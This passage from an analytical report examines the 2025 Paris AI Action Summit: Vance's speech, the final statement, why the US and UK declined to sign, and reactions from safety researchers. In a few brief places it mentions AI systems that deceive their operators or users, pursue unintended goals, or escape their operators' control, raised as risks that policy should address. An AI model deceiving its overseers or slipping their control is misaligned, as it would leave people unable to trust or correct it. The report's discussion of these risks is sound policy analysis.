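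Zvi went further and called Vance's claim a lie. He wrote that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had "vehemently opposed" all the relevant rules, in public and in private, and that support from Anthropic and Elon Musk had been lukewarm at best. There is only his word for what the companies said in private. Wildeford's claim that large technology companies mostly lobby against regulation was more cautious and fits the public record better. Vance's warning about capture was reasonable for licensing in 2023, but by February 2025 it described poorly who wanted safety rules.

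Many people who wanted safety regulations had no large company to protect. Brundage said he had left OpenAI partly so that others would take his policy views more seriously. He pointed to the International AI Safety Report, which he thought its organisers had shielded well from industry influence. He also said that company leaders now had little to gain from warning about catastrophic risks under an administration that did not want to hear it, "and yet they continue to talk about" them.

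Bouverot's commission had made the same argument a year before Vance. Its version also had a national element, which Vance left out, because the companies the commission had in mind were mostly American.

### Safety and censorship

Vance moved directly from incumbents to censorship. He said the AI revolution faced two threats: overregulation and "massive players looking to use the tech to censor or control users' thoughts".

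Vance criticized the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for its rules on "taking down content and policing so-called misinformation". He accepted that the internet should be "a safe place", but said that stopping adults from reading an opinion their government considers misinformation was a very different matter.

Vance also criticised AI image generators for "trying to tell us that George Washington was black" or that American soldiers in the First World War were women. He was probably referring to Google's Gemini, which produced similar false pictures in February 2024 until Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. He accused governments, businesses and non-profits of promoting "ahistorical social agendas" through AI.

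The Digital Services Act deals with what people post and read on platforms, and the GDPR with personal data. The historically false pictures came from a company's attempt to make its product more diverse, and no government safety rule required them. None of these cases concerns a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its operators' control. Vance did not call the GDPR or the image generators safety issues, and his complaints about them are not arguments against rules on those graver dangers.

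The omission of the AI Act is more surprising, because it was the only major European law that covered the most powerful models. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reported that Vance had called both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act onerous, but the transcript does not mention the AI Act by name. Vance presumably included it when he objected to rules that "strangle" AI, but he did not criticise any of its provisions on severe risks.

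Some safety work covered subjects that bothered Vance. The British safety institute had included bias and manipulation in its first testing plans. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown University lecturer who was glad to see existential risk pushed aside, counted disinformation among the serious dangers of AI and wanted testing institutes to look for algorithmic bias. Vance had reason to be wary of such tests because a government that tests for bias or disinformation has to decide what counts as either, but this was no reason to object to tests of whether a model would help with chemical weapons or deceive its operators.

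Vance said that the Trump administration would "ensure that AI systems developed in America are free from ideological bias". An administration can't ensure this without deciding which answers are biased, and that gives officials influence over what models tell people. In 2024 he had favored an approach that leaves the choice to users. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39*, he defended models with openly available weights as the best protection against left-wing bias and dismissed the risks of releasing them.

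The dispute over speech also predated the summit. Vance had suggested that the United States might reconsider its commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on X, Musk's social media platform, according to the Associated Press. Tasioulas and colleagues answered that countries with different histories can reasonably set different limits on speech. They argued that if "America First" was a principle and not just national selfishness, it should allow other countries to put their own values first too.

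### Theft, misuse and the closing concession

Vance did warn about some dangers of AI. Ten and a half minutes into the speech, he said that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He said the administration would "safeguard American AI and chip technologies from theft and misuse" and work with allies to stop adversaries from getting AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people". He didn't name China, but he warned his audience about cheap cameras and 5G equipment from authoritarian countries, and said that working with such regimes is never worthwhile in the long term.

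Brundage, who had come to Paris partly for a side event on AI security, was pleased. Because Vance mentioned AI separately from chips, Brundage took him to mean that companies should protect model weights and secret training methods from theft. Such protection takes years of preparation, since it may require secure chips and data centres. Brundage described security as in some respects "the new safety", a neglected problem that politicians from both parties could support working on. He said the test would be whether the government wrote security requirements into its contracts and told the industry that they were urgent.

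By promising to keep certain capabilities away from adversaries, Vance accepted that AI could be dangerous to the public. This overlaps with the Bletchley governments' concern about misuse but is much narrower, because Vance was talking only about hostile states. He did not mention accidents, or terrorists and criminals using American models that anyone can buy or download.

It was also the part of the speech closest to earlier policy. Trump had restricted exports of semiconductor technology to China in 2020, and Biden added controls in 2022 and tightened them a year later, as the Center for AI Safety had noted. Biden's government had also set up the taskforce on national-security testing within the American safety institute, though Vance did not mention the taskforce.

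The other passage on safety came in the last half-minute of the speech. Vance warned that holding back on AI could endanger what Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He said this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters", and that the focus now had to be on opportunity.

Brundage considered this remark important. He thought a leaked draft of the summit's final statement did even less to acknowledge a real problem. Because Vance had played down most risks and complained about European overreach, Brundage thought Vance might accept very light rules aimed only at the most extreme dangers, as long as large companies did not write them.

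Brundage admitted that this interpretation took some reading between the lines, and he probably read too much into Vance's words. Vance named no safety concern that he wanted to keep. Playing down smaller risks does not show that he took the extreme ones seriously, and he may have just been softening the end of a combative speech. Still, he could have left the sentence out, and later defenders of safety work in Washington could quote it.

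### What Vance rejected

Supporters mostly saw the speech as a rejection of regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* the same day. The article called the speech a "full-throated rejection" of European regulation based on the precautionary principle, which holds that authorities should restrict a technology until they have good reason to think it safe. R Street instead wanted "permissionless innovation", which lets people build first and deals with problems as they appear. It saw the speech as the end of a one-month change of course that began when Trump revoked Biden's order.

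R Street thought the most important part of the speech was Vance's appeal to Europeans to approach AI with optimism, which it took as an invitation to change course and join the United States against authoritarian uses of AI. It argued that excessive regulation would weaken Western companies and leave the market to autocracies, which would then have more influence over privacy and free speech around the world. This is a better argument for light regulation than the one about incumbents, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives for wanting rules. But it assumes that safety rules would slow Western companies enough to matter.

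R Street is less reliable on the earlier summits. It called their tone and recommendations "pessimistic and foreboding" and said "anti-innovation interest groups" had used them to try to slow or pause AI. Some campaigners did want a pause, but the governments endorsed innovation at both summits.

Writing in March for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Richards (2025) welcomed "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". He wanted the government to rely mainly on existing laws. He also warned that California, Colorado, Texas and Virginia were considering European-style rules, and called on Congress to adopt a single national strategy. Vance had not discussed state laws. The Chamber's members include many large companies, so its praise for his promise of fewer rules fits poorly with his suggestion that incumbents want regulation.

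Other admirers cared more about the politics. The Free Press' *Politician Gives Good Speech* praised the speech as perhaps the best example yet of a new mix of "nationalism and techno-optimism" in Trump's movement. David Sacks, who led AI policy in the White House, called it "a brilliant speech", a comment Zvi reported with some despair.

According to the transcript, Vance opened his speech by rejecting safety as the subject of a summit. The United States then declined to sign the final statement, which had little to do with safety. Vance also opposed "excessive" and "overly precautionary" regulation without describing any safety rule he would accept. He did not quite oppose all rules, since he asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI and promised that American law would treat large and small companies equally.

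Vance never mentioned safety work in the sense of testing models and researching their risks, so he did not reject it.

Vance did not mention the American safety institute, the companies' safety frameworks or the International AI Safety Report. MacCarthy thought this kind of work should continue under any name, and he saw the summit as a chance to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation without ending regulation. Vance did not rule this out in the speech. But Trump's review of Biden's AI policies was already under way, and two weeks after the speech MacCarthy wrote that the next thing to watch was whether the institute would survive.

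## The final statement and the two refusals to sign it

The summit closed in the early afternoon of 11 February, a few hours after Vance's speech. The French presidency published the summit's final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), that day. Dozens of governments signed it, including China's, but the United States and Britain did not, although both had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul.

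### What the signatories agreed to

The Paris statement is about 800 words long and not legally binding. The signatories affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- innovation without market concentration;
- uses of AI that are good for jobs and growth;
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet";
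- closer international cooperation on governance.

To deliver on these, they pointed to the public-interest AI platform, a network of observatories on jobs, and an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. The agency planned to launch the energy observatory on 10 April, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*. None of the three projects concerns dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

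On governance, the signatories called for a "global reflection" on many subjects, including safety, human rights, gender equality and intellectual property. They repeated a promise made at the United Nations to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, but did not say what either should decide.

The statement's one paragraph about safety is mostly about the past. In it, governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They did not ask whether companies had kept those commitments, and they left out the safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report and the severe-risk thresholds. There they promised only to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", meaning the spread of false or misleading material, and to continue work on transparency.

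The statement ends with a list of coming events, including an AI summit in Kigali and the 2025 World AI Conference. The list omits the next summit in the series, though Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that India would host it. Some European officials told CSIS that, with so few tangible results, they were thinking of asking for an end to the summits and relying on UN and other existing forums.

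### The wording compared with Bletchley and Seoul

The table shows how often four words appear in the body of each text, excluding titles, headings and lists of countries. The counts for "risk" include the plural and compounds such as "risk-based", but those for "security" leave out "cybersecurity".

| Text | Safety | Risk | Security | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 12 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
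| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 20 | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Length explains only part of the difference. The Bletchley declaration is longer than the Paris statement, but much less than three times as long, and the Seoul leaders used "safety" twice as often in a shorter text.

The word "safety" appears four times in the Paris statement, but how the signatories used it matters more than the count. It appears once in the name of the Bletchley summit, once in the praise for past cooperation, and once in the list of subjects for global reflection. The fourth use is in the phrase "Trust and Safety", which online platforms also use for the departments that deal with fraud and abusive content. That meaning fits the only risk mentioned in the text. At Bletchley, by contrast, governments had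 called for safety testing and given developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe.

Governments had already dropped the word "catastrophic" at Seoul, nine months before Paris, but the ministers there still wrote of "severe risks" and said what those were. The Paris signatories used no equivalent phrase and named no such danger.

"Security" is a less useful word to count. The Bletchley declaration uses it only in "food security", though the governments were plainly worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology. The Seoul ministers' statement uses it six times: four in "safety and security", one in the name of the UN Security Council, and one about food and energy. The Paris statement contains "secure" twice, both times beside "safe" and "trustworthy" in a general description of good AI. None of the four texts contains the phrase "national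 security", which became Britain's main reason for refusing to sign.

### How the text took shape

EU documents show that the statement was nearly finished before the leaders arrived. The European Commission told member states in November 2024 that it planned to take part in the summit and endorse its results, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). National officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the Commission submitted a "final version" on 4 February. The text was therefore already circulating in Europe six days before Trump's inauguration.

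The member states then had little time to approve the statement. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued on 5 February, gave them until noon the next day to vote yes or no. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the vote closed at 19:09 on 6 February, after extensions, with every delegation in favour. Italy added a reservation saying that it would decide later whether to join the public-interest AI platform, because it did not yet have enough details.

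The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, is almost identical to the text released four days later. Before the release, the organisers filled in the number of countries taking part and the names of the platform's founders, and added a footnote linking "multistakeholder dialogues" to an earlier UN process on the information society.

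One full sentence changed. In the EU's version, the signatories said, "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." In the final version, they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums that examine the subject.

The earlier sentence probably referred to a working group that France and India had set up to prepare for the summit. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations had met for seven months. They had looked for points of consensus on which to base a map of AI governance, covering everything from technical standards to safety frameworks. The final statement does not mention that work. The documents do not show who asked for the change or why, but it made an already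 cautious paragraph on governance more cautious.

The comparison also shows that "inclusive" and "sustainable" stayed in the title and the text, and that no one added a sentence on national security. If American and British negotiators asked for changes on these points in the last few days, they did not get them. A large revision would have been awkward by then, because the EU's member states had voted on a specific document and might have had to vote again.

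Some readers thought the agreement was stronger than its text supports. The Law Gazette reported that the signatories' promise of trustworthy AI would require "a strong, inclusive global governance framework". That phrase appears in neither the EU's version of the statement nor the signed one.

### Who signed, and how many

Canada's official copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement lists 58 countries as signatories, including the Vatican and all 27 EU members, along with the EU itself and the African Union Commission. Of the ten founding members of the network of AI safety institutes, only the United States and Britain did not sign. They were also the only G7 members not to sign.

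Four other governments, those of Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, had endorsed the Bletchley declaration and signed the ministers' statement at Seoul but did not sign in Paris. Their absence attracted far less attention than the American and British refusals, and it may mean less. Many other countries with people at the summit did not sign either, so a missing name does not prove that a government objected to the text. China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration and signed in Paris, but were not among the signatories at Seoul.

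Press counts of signatories vary for several reasons. The list released by the French presidency has 73 numbered lines, including UN bodies, research institutes, charities and the company Hugging Face. It lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Canada's copy includes Cambodia and lists Estonia once, which also makes 58 countries. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that the Élysée said on the day that more countries could still join. Cambodia may therefore have signed late, or someone may have typed the wrong name.

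Journalists then counted different parts of the list:

- The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) counted countries.
- The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* wrote of 60 countries, a total that matches the list only if it includes the EU and the African Union Commission.
- HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64 signatories. Stopping at the last major intergovernmental body in the first list, the Council of Europe, produces that number.

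The figure of 61 is harder to explain. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed it to the Élysée and took it to mean countries. CSIS took it to include regional blocs, while Climate Action added the EU and the African Union Commission to it and arrived at 63. Neither published list has 61 countries. Agence Europe wrote that around a hundred countries had called for coordinated governance, apparently confusing participants with signatories. The safest count for governments is 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission.

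### The American refusal

Agence Europe reported that the United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign. Information about its reasons comes from press reports that mostly cite unnamed people.

At lunchtime on 11 February, the Press Association, a British news agency, cited reports that Washington had raised concerns about the wording, including "sustainable and inclusive AI" (LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025)). A report in The Times, republished as Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, said the Americans had pushed to remove such language. An official from a signatory country who had attended the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off (republished as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*). CSIS mentioned both complaints,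 along with objections to references to diversity and the environment.

These accounts are compatible, and they fit the administration's other decisions. On his first day in office, Trump ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and began withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement. It would have been odd for his vice president to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI three weeks later. But the only source identified even by position is an official from a country that disagreed with the United States, and no American confirmed any of the accounts.

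Biden's government had signed similar wording at Seoul, so the American government had changed much more than the language had. The Seoul declaration had "inclusive" in its title. In it, the leaders promised to promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and the environmentally sustainable development of AI, and to strengthen cooperation on governance through the UN and other bodies.

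None of the reported objections concerned frontier safety, and the statement contained little on the subject to object to. Tasioulas and colleagues, who welcomed the move away from Bletchley's "AI safety" rhetoric, looked to Vance's speech to explain the American refusal. They thought some people might see the statement's call for inclusive AI and respect for international frameworks as the kind of "ideological bias" Vance had attacked.

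The statement's clearest conflict with Vance's speech is over "information integrity", the only risk that the signatories promised to keep addressing. Vance had complained about European rules on "so-called misinformation", which is much the same issue. This may have been another reason for the US to refuse to sign, although the press reports do not mention it.

### Britain's explanations

British officials said more, but took most of 11 February to give a substantive reason. At lunchtime Downing Street, the prime minister's office, would not comment on "live" discussions in Paris. It then said that Britain had been unable to agree to every part of the declaration and would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests", according to OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street told Reuters that discussions were continuing.

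By late afternoon, a spokesman had explained why Britain did not sign. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), he said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". Asked about upsetting France, he said Britain had always wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset". In the fuller quotation in The Times, he cited the government's continued support for its AI Safety Institute as proof, three days before ministers removed "safety" from the institute's name.

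That evening Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, said more vaguely that there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, 2025). The next morning another minister, Alex Norris, told Sky News that the government made its decisions "based on what's best for the British people" (LBC, *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, 2025).

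On 26 February, Vallance (2025) repeated the two objections almost word for word in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on behalf of the technology department. He did not answer the part of the question that asked whether the government intended to suggest amendments to the declaration.

In the most informative reply, on 7 March, Clark (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but was "not able to reach agreement on all parts". So British negotiators had sought particular wording and failed to get it, though Clark did not say what it was. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce.

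The last statement in the sequence was a letter of 24 July from Baroness Twycross, a culture minister, to a member of the House of Lords who had raised the subject earlier that month. Twycross (2025) repeated the February explanation and added that Britain still intended to legislate on AI, as part of "a broader global approach to AI security", and wanted to be among the world's leaders in that field. By then, ministers had given the same explanation for more than five months without identifying any passage they objected to.

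### Does the text bear out the British reasons?

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the declaration the UK government disagreed with. The Times also quoted him as saying that only a week earlier ministers had said they wanted AI used responsibly and in line with society's values. He hoped the refusal was not a rejection of "the vital governance AI needs".

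One answer to Birtwistle is that the government was objecting mainly to what the statement left out. The objection was accurate on national security, since the signatories named no threat from cyberattacks, weapons development or hostile states. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, but this doesn't do much to excuse the omission. According to the footnote, the earlier summits had the same limit, and they still dealt with the danger that civilian models might help people make weapons.

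The British government's other complaint also described the statement accurately. The statement mentions at least ten international bodies, agreements and processes but does not say which should do what. But Britain had accepted similar vagueness before. The Bletchley declaration, which it oversaw as host, refers four times to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". The Seoul leaders' declaration, which Starmer's predecessor signed, does not mention national security either, though the ministers' statement the next day covered some of the same dangers under "severe risks".

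Others who cared about safety also thought the statement was weak. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign it. Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, said in Computer Weekly's *UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement* that the text failed to build on the safety commitments of the earlier summits and offered no tools for holding technology companies accountable. The British government might have said something similar if it had refused on safety grounds, and someone could find the refusal puzzling and still think the statement inadequate.

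Weakness is not usually a reason to refuse to sign a non-binding statement, though. Britain could have signed and published its reservations, as Italy had done over the public-interest platform. Signing would not have stopped Britain from doing more on national security elsewhere.

A refusal makes more sense if the text contained something Britain could not accept. Clark's comment on the evening of 11 February suggests that it did, as does a remark by someone close to the British government, who told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". That remark is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that the wording was too vague. Britain could have found the text vague on governance and restrictive on something else, but then ministers should have been able to say what that was.

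Intellectual property is one possible reason for Britain's refusal. The statement included its protection among the subjects for global reflection, while British ministers were consulting on letting AI developers train models on copyright works unless the owners opted out. But Britain had signed a statement at Seoul that also mentioned protecting intellectual property. Britain also joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, so it is unlikely to have refused because it objected to "sustainable" AI.

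The cybersecurity agreement can be used to support or challenge Britain's official explanation for not signing the main statement. Britain may have signed the agreement because it dealt with security in a way the main statement did not. But if the summit had produced a separate text on one of the main security problems, a gap in the leaders' statement mattered less. Cybersecurity is only part of national security, so the agreement does not prove the official explanation false.

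Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, was more worried about Britain's reputation. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. He wanted stronger action against AI-generated misinformation, and said ministers should not leave decisions about misleading content to technology companies. The statement was particularly valuable to the charity because misinformation was the only risk it mentioned. But the signatories had only promised to "keep addressing" that risk, so a British signature would have secured little of the action Dudfield wanted.

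UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that he wanted to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's need for more energy. He also liked that Britain would keep its "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

### Alignment with Washington

Critics suspected that the advantage Flagg described was Britain's motive for not signing. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for people to have more say over data and AI, asked in Computer Weekly whether Britain objected to anything in particular or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". Figueiredo and Hersey also reported speculation that Britain mainly wanted to encourage further American engagement.

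The timing supports this suspicion. Early reports that Britain would not sign followed reports of American concerns, and officials gave their substantive reasons only after journalists noticed that both countries' names were missing. Britain also had a lot to lose from a quarrel with Trump. He was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect British exports, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately, to keep good relations with him.

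Downing Street denied the connection. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said. Starmer's office also said it was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner. Washington had not published its reasons, so this may have been true in a narrow sense. But it is hard to believe that British negotiators, who had spent weeks on the same text, did not know where their closest ally stood, especially as reports of the American concerns had already appeared that day.

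There is better evidence that Britain did not simply follow orders. It joined the sustainability coalition even though environmental language was one of the reported American objections. On the day before the refusal, Kyle, who represented Britain in Paris in Starmer's absence, said the government would not weaken its online safety rules to appease Washington. He also promised to go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including those of American companies. These were only promises, and in July Twycross was still writing about an AI law as an ambition. But a government that only wanted to please Trump would have had no reason to make them that week.

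Tasioulas and colleagues thought Britain refused to sign because it was aligning itself strategically with the United States and already preferred a less precautionary approach to regulation than the EU. Starmer had said in January that Britain would go its own way, testing and understanding AI before regulating it. That preference explains some of the difference between Britain and the EU, but it is a poor reason to reject a non-binding statement that contains no new regulation.

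The official reason and the American one could both be true. Clark's account of failed negotiations is specific enough to take seriously, and British ministers kept talking about national security long after the summit. But they had accepted weak wording before, alongside the United States. If the United States had signed in Paris, it seems unlikely that Britain would have been the only G7 country to refuse a text it largely agreed with, at a summit series it had founded. The American refusal probably turned reservations that Britain could have set aside into a reason not to sign. The best test of this would be the wording that British negotiators asked for, which ministers have not published.

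## How safety researchers and others reacted

Some of the summit's strongest critics were in Paris the week before it opened, when the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The association's president is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association For Safe And Ethical AI*, he told the audience that the human race was about to board an aeroplane that had to stay in the air for ever, with no safety standards in place.

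The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies. Most attendees already wanted safeguards, as one of them pointed out in the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), and the harder task was to engage people who worried about competitiveness or distrusted government oversight.

A few days before the summit, *Leaked*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, published the full text of a 30 January draft of the Paris statement, so critics could read it before any government signed. The final text was almost the same. The draft included the cautious sentence about "efforts and discussions" on AI governance that the EU's copy of 7 February lacked, so that sentence was not written at the last minute.

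Critics of the statement and the summit mainly complained that governments said too little about catastrophic risk, accepted no binding duties, and showed no sense of how soon very powerful systems might arrive. These complaints don't depend on each other, though many critics made more than one.

### Too little on catastrophic risk

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that Russell called the draft's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". This is an overstatement, since the signatories promised to keep addressing risks to information, but Miotti was right that the draft included no action on the dangers governments had named at Bletchley and Seoul.

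Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, was more polite. In a statement that Zvi reproduced, he said the summit had included important discussions about innovation in health and the environment. He thought the promised benefits would come only if governments dealt realistically with the risks of frontier models. He wrote that the science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them "much more seriously", and that the summit had "missed this opportunity".

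Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* also described a testy exchange between Bengio and Fu Ying, a former Chinese official now at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu, who like Bengio wanted work on the risks, said that tensions between the United States and China were making it harder to develop AI safely.

The Future of Life Institute had hoped for much more from France. Its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* asked for independent expert assessments of the risks of autonomous AI, live demonstrations at the summit, and international safety standards. As late as 31 January, its head of summits, Bello (2025), expected the organisers to present the International AI Safety Report in Paris. She also expected a multilateral agreement on AI's environmental impact, which turned out to be the Coalition for Sustainable AI.

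Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, told the news agency AFP before the summit that France was "a wonderful champion of international collaboration" and could lead the rest of the world. The News International carried the AFP report. After the summit, he complained to the Financial Times that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley, and MacCarthy took the title of his article from that remark.

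Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who attended the summit, described these hopes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI. He wrote that the safety community had expected the organisers to respect the process that Bletchley started, even if their priorities had changed, but "they were wrong." He included himself among those who had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

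Trump's election surprised many people, but the French agenda should not have, because Bouverot had explained it publicly the previous July.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just lowered its priority. Participating organisations hurriedly arranged events in hotels around Paris, where researchers presented new security threats and the companies' safety frameworks. Researchers discussed the International AI Safety Report in a back room. The programme kept a theme on trust, so "excised" is too strong.

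David Leslie, who directs research on ethics and responsible innovation at the Alan Turing Institute in London, also thought the statement did too little about "real-world risks and harms". *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) reports that he meant harms that had already become obvious to researchers as companies released AI systems on a large scale. He also wanted more discussion of fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and of access to computing power in poorer ones. France had presented its summit as the place to discuss these subjects. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose main worry was advanced AI, likewise found that speakers had said little about current harms. If they were right, the organisers had not simply shifted attention from distant dangers to present ones.

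### No binding commitments

The Bletchley and Seoul declarations were not binding either, so critics were objecting to the direction the summits were taking. Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued after Bletchley that later summits should move towards binding commitments, and in a comment that Zvi quoted, he wrote that "we've slammed the brakes". Transformer called for an end to "polite summit declarations", and the Center for AI Policy argued that safety should not depend on AI companies regulating themselves.

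Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, blamed the diplomatic process, telling Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, they often end up with platitudes. On fundamental rights, she said, the signatories had "just committed to talking more… so much for an AI 'Action' Summit". Her criticism fits the statement well, and it is also a reason to doubt that a summit this large could have agreed on binding rules for frontier models.

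The companies' safety frameworks were the closest thing to an enforceable result. Wildeford was pleased that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had published new ones before the summit. Mistral had promised one at Seoul but had not published it, and he thought nobody seemed to care. The French government was especially well placed to ask Mistral for an explanation because it had promoted the company throughout the summit.

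Zvi read the new frameworks and found them very uneven:

- Microsoft planned to test models throughout training, and used the amount of computation in training as one trigger for its checks. He was pleasantly surprised, but saw no practical barrier if its managers decided to get around the rules.
- Amazon was detailed on protecting its systems from attackers and vague about catastrophic risks.
- xAI named the tests it would use but not the scores that would lead it to take precautions. It admitted that its plans for loss of control were unfinished, and marked every page as a draft.
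- Meta, in his view, had written its framework with open disdain for the whole exercise.

The gap in xAI's draft matters because companies at Seoul had promised to set thresholds by the Paris summit. Zvi thought voluntary promises could work if there were few companies, they were willing to cooperate, outsiders could monitor them, and governments would step in when something went wrong. He believed that only the first condition, a small number of companies, held at the time. Biden's reporting rules would have helped outsiders monitor the companies, but Trump had revoked them.

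Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a middle course. In a statement published by Anthropic, he welcomed the frameworks but said governments needed to "enforce the transparency of these plans" and help measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons development and autonomous AI, partly through outside evaluators. Enforced transparency would let the public see whether a company kept its own promises, without requiring any particular safeguard. Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, so such a rule would probably have been less of a burden for it than for companies that were just starting.

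### No sense of how soon

Amodei's statement was mainly about how quickly AI was advancing. He wrote that AI systems might have abilities comparable to those of a new country of highly intelligent people, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. He called the summit a "missed opportunity" and named three subjects that he said should top the agenda of the next one.

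He wrote that democracies had to lead in AI and stop authoritarian countries from using it for military dominance, which required more attention to the supply of chips and the machines that make them. He said governments also had to discuss security risks more fully, including misuse by terrorists and AI systems that deceive their users or pursue unintended goals. He wanted them to prepare for what could be the largest change to the labour market in history, first by measuring AI's effects on work and later with policies to share the benefits. Anthropic had released an index of how people used its models for work that same week.

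Amodei did not ask governments to repeat Bletchley. Vance could have accepted his first demand almost as it stood, and Bouverot had made the future of work one of her five themes. But Amodei's demands are in tension with each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in his RUSI commentary that a "race to the bottom" among the leading nations was the most direct route to losing control of very capable AI. A government told to stay ahead of China and to be more careful will find the first easier. Amodei would answer that a secure lead gives democracies time for safety work, but he did not say in this statement how large the lead would have to be or when they should use it.

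Others found the lack of urgency more alarming than any wording in the final text. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, compared the policymakers in Paris to people on horseback trying to fit seatbelts to a passing Lamborghini, a line that Wildeford and Zvi repeated. Transformer wrote that, if the leading developers were right, perhaps two years remained before the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

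These forecasts came largely from people who were raising money to build the technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, answered this objection by pointing out that AI systems had done astonishingly well in the previous three months on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning tests designed to be hard for them, and that investors had committed hundreds of billions of dollars. The investment shows only that investors believed the forecasts. But he asked only that people take seriously the possibility that the companies would do what they said.

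An anonymous AI governance expert had suggested to Transformer a statement that would have met this complaint, in which governments would say they intended to prepare for the possibility of AGI in the next few years. Governments could have signed it without believing any company's timetable for AGI.

### Critics of the statement and the American refusal

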